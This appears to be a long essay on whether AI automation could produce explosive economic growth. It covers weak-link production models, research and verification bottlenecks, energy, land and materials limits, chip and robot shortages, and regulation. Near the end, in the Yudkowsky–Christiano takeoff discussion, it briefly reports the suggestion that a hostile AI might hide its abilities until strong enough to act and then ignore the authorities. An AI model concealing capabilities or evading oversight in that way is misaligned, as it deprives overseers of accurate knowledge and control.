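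The calculation also assumes that machines tend to take over tasks that use at least an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The calculation further assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast if nobody could use them for new tasks, which seems unlikely.

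### Three long-run cases

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set β, the measure of diminishing returns to research, at 3. The long-run result depends on what happens to the last tasks done by people.

| Tasks left to people | Long-run growth per person | Capital's share of income |
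|---|---|---|
| None after a definite date | Explodes | 100% |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Depends on how fast machines improve | About 36% |
| 3% forever | Falls to about 0.5% a year | 0% |

In the last case, growth eventually matches the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, and workers receive all the income.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, past patterns continue, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then rises from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. The three cases look almost the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth data which one the country was heading for.

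The other set assumes that every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, which gives a lead of 9.5 points. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, which did not happen, so 2060 is better read as roughly 40 years after machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers.

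The model is also very sensitive to its settings. In the middle case, long-run growth of output per person is

g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly ideas lead to further ideas through automation and investment. On past patterns Φ is 0.95, so with population growing 1 percent a year, growth would very slowly approach 19 percent. If Φ were 0.9, the limit would be 9 percent. If it were above 1, as in the computer version, where it is about 2, growth would explode.

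The results have already changed a good deal between versions. The table compares Jones and Tonetti's January and March drafts and the slides Charles Jones presented in May.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | At least 5 | At least 3 | – |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | – |
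| Extra income per person by 2060, past patterns | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if everything improves like computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

The estimated gain from infinitely productive cognitive work changed too. The January draft, as quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* (2026), put it at 50 percent because it used a σ of one half. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones and Tonetti were using a σ of 0.2. Every revision so far has kept the slow acceleration on past patterns, but the individual numbers are provisional.

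### Bottlenecks in research

Tasks that resist automation also hold back research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI became infinitely good at some of the laboratory's tasks. The laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and materials and the rest on people. With σ at one half, the results are as follows.

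| What AI does infinitely well | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 1.4 times |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2.25 times |
| Those plus a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times |
| Those plus half of the human tasks | 9 times |
| Those plus 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

The 2.25 is larger than the 1.5 that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for the same σ and cost share. This is because his laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that still limit its output, which changes the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

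The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than extreme intelligence. To make progress ten times faster, AI would have to take over more than half of the human tasks. This may be possible in mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but it is much harder in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. He also notes that the speedup in research fades if new ideas get harder to find. With a β of 3 and λ (which allows for duplicated research) at 1, a permanent tenfold rise in research effort eventually leaves technology only about 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been.

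His evidence for σ comes partly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median field had a σ of about one half. But the study measured how people's abilities combine with each other, not with machines. He also points out that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that research has weak links, but it cannot give a precise value for σ.

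### Checking the machines' work

If AI did most research and office work, people might still have to check it, and that checking could become the last step limiting output. Suppose a report takes nine hours to write and one hour to check. If AI writes it instantly, an analyst can finish ten times as many reports, but no further improvement in the writing will raise that number. The same rule applies to computer programs with several parts, where it is called Amdahl's law. Consistent with this, studies of firms that use AI to write code find that the amount of code rises a lot but the number of finished products rises far less.

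Reviewers also need expertise, which people usually acquire by doing the work themselves. If beginners no longer write reports, there may be fewer good reviewers in 20 years.

But people don't need to check everything. Suppose a check costs $50 and an undetected mistake costs $100,000. If an AI system makes a mistake once in 100 reports, skipping the check costs $1,000 on average, so the check is worth doing. If it makes a mistake once in 10,000 reports, skipping the check costs only $10 on average. Someone first has to check about 30,000 reports without finding a mistake to establish that the error rate is that low, but a developer can spread the cost of those checks over every copy of the system. Software can also do some of the checking itself, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof.

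The need for human verification will probably last longest where mistakes are very serious and take years to show, as with bridges or new drugs, but it seems less likely to limit the whole economy forever. People may want to keep deciding what to make or study even if machines would choose well. But setting a goal takes little time compared with reaching it, so a few human decisions could direct a great deal of automated work.

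### How fast machines would have to take over

Weak links slow growth only if machines are slow to remove them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at roughly

g = h + x/(1−σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table sets h to zero, close to its estimated value since 1950, and σ to 0.3.

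| Growth per person | Human tasks taken over each year | Time for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3.3 years |

The first row is the past rate. Growth of 30 percent is possible even when weak links strongly constrain output, but machines would have to keep halving the number of human tasks every 3.3 years. If σ were 0.5, each halving could take 4.6 years. The speed of automation therefore matters much more than the exact value of σ. This explains why Davidson and colleagues find that weak links do not prevent a growth explosion if automation advances fast enough.

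Automation could be that fast in some fields. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research imply that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by about two thirds a year. It is much less clear whether the rest of the economy could follow. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn new tasks from data that production generates, and even when they eventually take over every task, they take over the last ones very slowly. The share left to people falls as a power of time, so if it halves between year 1 and year 2, the next halving takes two years and the one after that takes four. Even with this slow finish, growth explodes in the model once capital accumulates, while wages stagnate.

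*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives several reasons to expect faster automation than Jones and Tonetti do. One is that their model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because those are the most expensive. That incentive is real, but hospitals and schools have had good reason to replace expensive labour for a century, and the 1.7 percent rate already includes whatever they achieved. The objection would matter only if research responded more strongly to the incentive as other costs disappeared, or if AI made the hard tasks easier to automate.

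The same essay suggests counting AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti's equations already count a machine that does a worker's task as capital, so calling it a worker changes nothing. A system that can learn most jobs would change the result, because it could take over many tasks at once and make x jump, whereas past machines mostly took over one task at a time. People and machines may also share a task, which Jones and Tonetti rule out. If a nurse with an AI assistant can look after twice as many patients, the weak link improves even though a person still does the work.

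The model's parameters may also not keep their past values. AI might help researchers search existing knowledge and choose better experiments, which would change λ and β. It might also change σ, if firms redesign products to need less human work. These changes are plausible, but so far the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. Even the past value of σ is uncertain, as the January draft's shift from one half to 0.3 and then 0.2 shows.

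Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks robots will match typical human workers at general labour around 2030. Jones and Tonetti instead expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. His strongest point is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. His case for robots is weaker because it relies on extending METR's measurements of software tasks to physical work and on two research systems with improving dexterity, and neither shows that robots could do most physical jobs cheaply within four years. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning that automation can be slow, since the US defence research agency DARPA held a robot car race in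 2005, more than 20 years ago.

Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That would be true for tasks that robots could do, because the economy could build more robots. But he expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy, and σ would still determine how much a shortage of those held back everything else.

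## Land, energy, materials and the speed of building

Even if robots replaced every worker, they would still need energy, metal and land. Some of the resulting limits are permanent, such as the finite number of atoms in the solar system. Others apply over the next few years, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

### Atoms and value

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, calculated that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for another 10,000 years, it would double about 667 times and end up 10^200 times as large. Our galaxy has roughly 10^70 atoms, so with ten billion people today, each atom would have to support 10^140 people at the present standard of living, according to the passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017). After 3,000 years at this pace, each atom would already have to support one person.

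Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, ran a similar calculation in *This Can't Go On* with slower growth of 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's reasoning in 2009, writing on Econlib that "economics is about value, not matter". He argued that if people enjoy virtual goods as much as real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from getting richer.

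Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* considers this reply under very generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who feels that good all year round. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (He gets 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this barely changes the result.) Another 1,200 years of growth at that rate would require lives 20 billion times better still.

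Karnofsky accepts that his argument is not a proof. In the comments on *This Can't Go On*, a reader quotes Toby Ord's point that a region of space probably has finitely many possible states, but nobody knows how valuable the best one is. Karnofsky's argument is convincing against 10,000 more years of 2 percent growth, but it gives almost no information about the next hundred years. Caplan's point is much stronger over decades, when better software and medicine could easily add value without using much more material.

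### How long the sunlight would last

Energy sets a nearer limit. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 18 terawatts of energy, so energy use could rise nearly 10,000-fold before it equalled all the sunlight. If energy use rises in step with output, the time to reach that point depends only on the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Until use equals the sunlight reaching Earth | Until use equals the Sun's whole output |
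|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 400 years | 1,350 years |
| 10% | 96 years | 320 years |
| 30% | 35 years | 117 years |

The first row's calculation is by the physicist Tom Murphy, as reported by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He chose 2.3 percent because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. In the last row, which matters more for automation, growth of 30 percent a year would reach the limit within a working lifetime, but by then output would be almost 10,000 times today's. A limit on the level of output can therefore allow decades of extremely fast growth.

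Heat would become a problem well before energy use equalled all the sunlight reaching the Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a model in which the Earth warms until it radiates as much power as it receives, and that radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. By this formula, extra heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or nearly 70 times today's energy use, would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and melting ice and extra water vapour would add to the warming. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach that level after 16 years, and the oceans would boil after 36. Solar power largely avoids the problem, since most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway. The heat limit applies mainly to nuclear power, fusion and fossil fuels.

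DSHR's Blog argues that efficiency cannot bypass this limit. Efficiency does not change how much heat the planet can shed, but it does raise the output from each unit of energy. technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) replies that efficiency gains lead people to use more energy in total, and concludes that AI cannot cause explosive growth. But the table already assumes no efficiency gains, with energy use rising as fast as output, and it still allows one or two decades of 30 percent growth.

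Energy use could rise more slowly than output, as it has in the United States since 2000. It could also rise faster, at least for a while, because an economy building machines as fast as possible would make much more steel and cement than today's economy does.

### Fixed factors in the production function

Land enters the production function as an input that investment cannot increase. If machines do all the work, output is

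Y = A · K^a · N^(1−a)

where K is the stock of machines, N is the fixed amount of land, and 1 − a is land's share of income. If a is 0.8, doubling the machines raises output by only 74 percent. As machines crowd onto the same land, each adds less output, and growth stops once investment only covers wear, as it does with a fixed workforce.

A fixed supply of land can take a long time to stop growth. Suppose land's share is 20 percent, machines wear out at 5 percent a year, and their number starts out growing at 30 percent. Without any new technology, that growth falls to 10 percent after about 25 years, when output is 30 times its starting level. It stops only when output is 2,400 times its starting level. If land's share were 5 percent, the fall to 10 percent would take about a century.

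Improving technology keeps growth going even when land is fixed. In the long run, output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by land's share, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year supports 5 percent growth when land's share is 20 percent.

Growth can even accelerate if the extra output pays for more research. A 1 percent increase in machines directly raises output by *a* percent, and the research it pays for eventually raises output by another λ/β percent. If *a* + λ/β is greater than 1, output per machine rises as machines accumulate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take λ/β to be about 0.32 from the work of Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if *a* is above 0.68. To prevent this, land and other fixed inputs would need to account for nearly a third of the response of output to inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu think the combined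 returns to labour and capital are now well above 0.68.

This calculation assumes that land's share stays constant. If machines are a poor substitute for land, the share rises as land gets scarce, and land becomes a weak link. With land at 5 percent of costs and σ at one half, the weak-link formula caps output at 20 times its starting level. At 30 percent annual growth, output would reach that cap in about 11 years. An economy could therefore pass the 0.68 test at first and fail it later. Taller buildings and indoor farming suggest that land is fairly easy to replace, but nobody has tested this at 20 times today's output.

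### How fast machines could build machines

Today's GDP is a poor guide to how much output an automated economy would get from a unit of capital, because it includes things like haircuts and films that don't help build machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the mix of industries that could copy itself fastest. He used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, records of their equipment, and a method invented by the mathematician John von Neumann. In the resulting mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction 20 percent instead of 5.

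The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

| Obstacles included | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel supply need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
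| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Construction time matters because a factory produces nothing until it is finished. In an economy that doubles every year, a project that ties up money for two years costs four times as much, counting lost output, as one built at once. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because money is spent gradually during construction, an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

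Mining is a small obstacle to growth because it is only about 1 percent of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment for the same output, the growth rate would fall only from 79 to 77 percent a year. (These are continuously compounded rates, so 79 percent means doubling in under 11 months.) Oil is a bigger obstacle, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves.

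The speed of growth depends most on the share of output that people reinvest. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He expects countries to reinvest more than that, since a country that saved less than its rivals would soon fall behind.

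The table is probably too optimistic about energy. The row that doubles the cost of mining is also supposed to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, and it gives a growth rate of 70 percent with plants running day and night. But when Binder models full electrification directly, the rate is 45 percent with solar panels and batteries and 50 percent with nuclear power. If construction time and consumption reduced the solar figure in the same proportion as in the table, the economy would still grow by more than 20 percent a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

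The cost of computing is also very uncertain. Binder uses an estimate that a computer needs 10^15 operations a second to match a brain, from a range that spans four orders of magnitude. If both robots and computing cost ten times more, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 to 18 months with plants running day and night. Estimates at the top of the range would lengthen it further.

Binder describes a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, as in line with his own. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, summarises his result as roughly one doubling a year. These estimates all assume full automation, so they are not evidence about whether it will happen. Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP. Ten times as many machines would not mean ten times the GDP if machines became very cheap and people spent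 most of their money on human services.

The first doubling would take longer than later ones, because almost none of the automated factories exist yet. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the existing economy invests a fraction f of its output in an automated sector that grows at rate g. If the sector needs κ units of capital for each unit of yearly output, total output has doubled after

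t = ln(1 + g · κ/f) / g

With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, the first doubling takes about six years if f is 5 percent and nearly four if f is 20 percent. Spending more at the start makes the first doubling come sooner but doesn't change the long-run rate.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling times could fall to four to eight months if factories use their plants more fully and build cheap equipment that wears out sooner. Part 4 looks at the energy needed to build power plants. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. Current solar power takes over a year. A minimal design with panels that last only one year might allow doubling in ten days to a month, though this is an estimate of what physics allows, not a forecast. The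 design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and at about 100 terawatts it would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine.

### Chips, memory and power in 2026

An automated economy would have to start with today's factories, and some of its most important inputs are already scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. That capacity has grown since, but it would have to grow much further before AI workers could outnumber people.

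The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, has been short of capacity for packaging them since 2023. SK hynix, a large maker of the memory used with those chips, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. These are physical shortages that money and permits would not relieve until new factories opened, which usually takes years.

Equipment shortages and administrative delays both slow new power plants. By 2025, buyers of large gas turbines were waiting years for delivery because only a few companies make them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with under two years in 2008. Some of that time goes into building lines and transformers, and some into studies, negotiations and permits. The proposed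 plants waiting for a connection at the end of 2023 had about twice the capacity of all existing American plants, though developers withdraw most requests.

Physical shortages tend to shrink because high prices encourage companies to build more turbine and memory factories. Permitting delays can persist, because a permit can take just as long however valuable the project is.

Robot production would also face shortages. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output of all kinds of robots grows about 26 percent a year, doubling roughly every three years. Makers of precision reducers, the compact gearboxes in robot joints, can currently supply enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times the number now produced. At that rate, making 20 million would take 40 years. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of full automation, which would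 first require the gearbox industry to expand greatly.

### How much growth a limit still allows

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much faster growth could get before reaching them. They estimate that built-up areas, which cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, could expand nearly 100-fold, and that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold. Their energy estimate is too low, because they use about a quarter of the usual value for sunlight and twice the usual value for energy consumption.

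They conclude that a 100-fold expansion permits explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. Over 20 years, that averages 26 percent a year, slightly below their threshold of 30 percent, although a single year above the threshold would satisfy their definition. Building on all habitable land would also leave no farms or forests. If people were willing to build on only a tenth of it, and did not build upwards or use land more efficiently, growth of 30 percent a year would use up that land in about seven years.

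Their complaint is fair, and it applies to the claim that thermodynamics rules out explosive growth. But an economy could have plenty of land and sunlight and still be unable to build quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years, so explosive growth would need only twice that peak. This comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because China could buy machines from richer countries and copy their methods, while the first fully automated economy would have to make much of its equipment for the first time.

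## Whether institutions would restrain an automated economy

The first automated economy would need approval for its factories, mines and power lines, and for many of the goods and services it sold. If today's rules stayed in force, they might keep growth near 2 percent a year, however capable the machines were.

### Dourado's argument

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, made this case in 2023 by going through the economy sector by sector. His argument has three premises:

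1. Rules and politics, not a lack of technology, hold back the largest sectors, including housing, energy, transport and health care.
2. AI does not change those rules or politics.
3. The sectors that AI can freely transform are too small to matter much.

He concludes that AI could add little to growth, however capable it becomes.

The main evidence comes from computers. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The internet and the smartphone came later, yet TFP growth picked up only between 1995 and 2005. Dourado had expected the internet to make estate agents cheaper, but in 2023 they still charged nearly 6 percent of the sale price on most American homes. New power lines, mines and wind farms still faced years of delay and lawsuits. Dourado expects AI to transform media companies because they need few permits. But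 media is only about 2 percent of world GDP, and people already have far more to watch than they have time for.

The investor Marc Andreessen made nearly the same argument at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, as Brown (2026), in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*, reports. He contrasted fast-changing industries such as technology and media with health care, education and housing, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". He expects this to limit both job losses and growth. Andreessen co-leads a Fed task force on jobs and productivity, so his view could affect the central bank's growth forecasts. He also invests in AI companies, which would gain from lighter regulation. (Charles Jones, whose growth models appear in several earlier sections, belongs to the same task force and is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic.)

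Slow productivity growth despite computers is weaker evidence than it seems that institutions would restrain an automated economy. Rules may explain the slow growth, but so may weak links in production and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It helps to test each premise of the argument separately.

### Drug trials

Drug trials are a good test of the first premise because regulators control every stage. Dourado cites an estimate that the cost per patient has risen from $10,000 to $500,000. He attributes most of the rise to dysfunction in the industry, which could include bad contracts and poor management as well as regulation.

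Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A new vaccine normally takes about a decade. Development went faster because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped stages they usually run one after another, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Most of the usual decade is therefore not technically necessary, which supports the first premise.

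But part of the remaining year was not bureaucratic delay either, because the trials had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. Suppose a trial needs 150 people to fall ill, and 15,000 volunteers receive a dummy vaccine. If 1 in 100 of them catches the disease each year, the trial takes a year. If 1 in 10 does, it takes about five weeks. The Covid trials were quick partly because so many people were catching Covid. Repealing a law would not shorten the wait when a disease is rare or develops slowly.

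AI could also lead to more new drugs without any change in the rules. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI helped companies choose better candidates and two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. In *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with the economist Clancy, the AI researcher Besiroglu adds that AI could predict which drugs are toxic and design more informative trials. Clancy fairly calls such hopes speculative. Still, the first premise is only partly true of medicine, since rules raise the cost of each trial but technology helps determine how many drugs the trials yield.

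### Building permits

For the second premise, suppose a permit for a block of flats takes 24 months. The builder spends 4 months preparing documents, the application waits 8 months for an official to read it, and hearings and appeals take 12. If AI did all the paperwork on both sides, the permit would take 12 months. AI could therefore shorten the time the rules take without changing the rules themselves.

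The 12 months of hearings are harder to shorten, because objectors often understand the plans and want to keep their view, their parking or the value of their homes. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* suggests that language models could write letters supporting new housing and argue for better legislation. The commenter acknowledges that objectors would use them too, but hopes the side with better facts would gain more.

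That hope is probably too optimistic where a single successful challenge can stop a project. If a builder has a 90 percent chance of defeating each challenge, the project has a 73 percent chance of surviving three. If AI lowers the cost of objecting so much that there are ten challenges, the chance falls to 35 percent. Cheaper legal work would help builders most where officials must approve any plan that meets published standards, and could hurt them where neighbours can appeal repeatedly.

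Rules do change eventually. Dourado complained that supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years, but in June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the 1973 ban. The second premise is therefore a reasonable assumption for the next few years but a poor one for the next fifty. Clancy also expects governments to update their rules for advanced AI through "the slow and messy world of democratic policymaking".

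### What frozen sectors would cost

Even if the first two premises were completely true, the conclusion would depend on how much of the economy they covered. Health care is about 18 percent of US GDP and housing about 16 percent, so 40 percent is a reasonable round figure for Dourado's four sectors combined. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show how much output would rise if some sectors stayed frozen and the rest became infinitely productive.

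| Frozen share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 60% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |

With 40 percent of the economy frozen and a σ of one half, output would rise 2.5 times and then stop until the frozen sectors themselves improved. Although this is a level effect, it would add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 20 years. Even at a σ of 0.3, it would add about 2 points, roughly doubling the usual rate.

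So frozen sectors rule out endless acceleration, but they keep growth at 2 percent only if the third premise also holds. If AI could transform only media, the gain would be tiny. But manufacturing, retail, finance, software and business services add up to far more than 2 percent of GDP, and Dourado does not examine them. His argument is most convincing if AI will make those sectors somewhat better, as the internet did, and much less convincing if AI will automate them.

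The effect also depends on what the rules freeze. A housing limit caps the number of homes, so extra builders cannot raise output. A rule that a licensed nurse must attend each patient caps how many patients one nurse can see, but not the number of nurses. If people displaced by AI could move into the frozen sectors and do the work as well as those already there, output in the example would rise 6.25 times instead of 2.5.

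Some of the change needs no permission. Brown reports that the head of Providence, a large non-profit health system, told the Fed conference that AI tools for transcribing appointments save some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. A doctor who has six hours a day for patients and gains two more would have a third more time for them, in a sector that Andreessen classed as slow to change. This is one executive's account of some of his doctors, not an average, and nobody knows yet whether they will use the time to see more patients.

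### The price of blocking growth

Rules that cost little today might become very expensive if the rest of the economy grew much more productive. In the example with a σ of one half, if the free sectors become ten times as productive, output rises to about 2.2 times its old level, and the frozen sectors' share of all spending rises from 40 to 87 percent. An extra home or hospital visit is then worth about 4.7 times as much as before.

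Another comment in the *Heretical thoughts on AI* discussion concludes that local opposition and excessive regulation matter when GDP grows by 2 or 3 percent but probably won't when it grows by 20 or 30. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument about rules on AI itself. They think AI able to replace most workers could raise output by several orders of magnitude, giving governments and companies strong reasons to remove or get around restrictions.

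But the people who profit from a restriction would also have more to lose. In the same example, the price of an existing home also rises 4.7-fold relative to other goods, so its owner has nearly five times as much reason to oppose new building nearby. By Olson's reasoning, the owners would also organise more easily than the people looking for a home. A higher price makes a bargain more valuable but does not guarantee one. Very high prices might anger the public enough to produce reform, or they might give existing owners far more money to lobby against it.

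Clancy adds that this reply partly assumes what it sets out to prove. Governments would feel overwhelming pressure to reform only if AI had already made the rest of the economy vastly more productive. If drug trials, the need for data and many small rules slowed AI first, that pressure might never arise.

### Why lasting restraint might need every country

Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways regulation could slow AI. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain work such as unsupervised medicine, or use copyright law to keep data away from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think restrictions would have to last for decades, possibly worldwide, to keep growth at historical rates, and they judge this unlikely.

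Their main reason is that training gets cheaper. In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Governments can watch a few enormous data centres, but they would need extraordinary surveillance to watch everyone who could spend $10,000 on training.

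This argument works well against limits on training but poorly against limits on use. A cheap model does not help an unlicensed company open a hospital, because inspectors only need to find the hospital. Bans on use also don't need a treaty, because if every rich country independently protects its doctors, lawyers and homeowners, the result looks much like global coordination.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI control to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, which is much tighter in some countries. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Nine countries have them after about 80 years, which is in one sense a great success. But those nine produce more than half of the world's output, so an equally successful limit on AI would still let most of the world economy automate.

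Their historical example is weaker. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers defeated both bans. That shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from foreigners who want it, but not whether a country would let its own people use it. In Prescott and Parente's theory, coalitions block better methods at home for a long time.

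A single permissive country could still raise world growth a great deal. If a country with 1 percent of world output grew at 30 percent a year while the rest grew at 2 percent, world growth would pass 10 percent after about 15 years, and the country's output would equal the rest of the world's combined after about 19. Its neighbours would presumably want to copy it long before then. But at the start the country would depend on others for chips, machinery and fuel, which a rival government could refuse to sell.

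Copying would also be uneven across sectors. Cheap foreign machines would put pressure on protected factories everywhere, in line with Parente and Prescott's case for trade. But a flat in central London cannot be imported, and a nurse's visit requires the nurse to be there. One permissive country could therefore do much more to loosen restrictions on manufacturing elsewhere than on housing or personal care.

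### Whether the effect would appear in GDP

The robot and AI industries need fewer kinds of permission than housing and health care, so they might grow quickly even if those sectors remained stagnant. This possibility is central to a long online argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual transition.

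Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about what the economy will look like just before AI becomes extremely powerful. Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles roughly every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises the dispute. He reasons that a slightly worse version of any powerful system usually comes first, that this version is already useful, and that companies will invest heavily in anything so profitable.

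Yudkowsky expects GDP to stay on trend until an AI can ignore the authorities, because he thinks bureaucracy would keep AI's effects small before then. Developers can design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. Regulation is the main obstacle to cheaper aircraft. Governments that wanted to double GDP could already open their borders and allow more housing, and he expects them to forbid AI from building houses too. He thinks companies might know how to make a self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ends.

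Christiano replies that an automated economy would first build factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments may refuse to allow these, but he thinks it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky answers that the whole developed world already rejects open borders, and that regulators in different countries make almost exactly the same mistakes.

Christiano's argument seems stronger than the opposing one when applied to industry. Countries are alike in restricting immigration and housing, but they compete for chip factories and often pay companies to build them. Self-driving taxis also suggest that permission comes place by place, since several American cities have had them for some time while many other places have none. But even rapid industrial growth might appear as only modest GDP growth if machines became very cheap.

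Yudkowsky is right that GDP could be a poor warning signal. Vaccine approval slows the economy without slowing AI research, because developers need almost no permission to improve software. An AI company could therefore have systems far more capable than anything hospitals or builders were allowed to use. Astral Codex Ten adds that GDP could also mislead because a hostile AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act.

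Friction might make the change more abrupt. Christiano accepts that a sudden take-off is likely if people at first refuse, or are unable, to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then start doing so. The same could happen in the wider economy. If rules kept AI out of transport for 15 years and a government then repealed them all at once, 15 years of improvements would arrive within a few years.

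Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet, because nobody would be left to settle it if Yudkowsky's main prediction came true. They came closest with a bet on whether the world economy would grow 10 percent in a single year, excluding recovery from a slump. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said it would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast. Growth has come nowhere near that rate, but this doesn't favor either view, because both expect growth to look ordinary at first.

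### Many small obstacles

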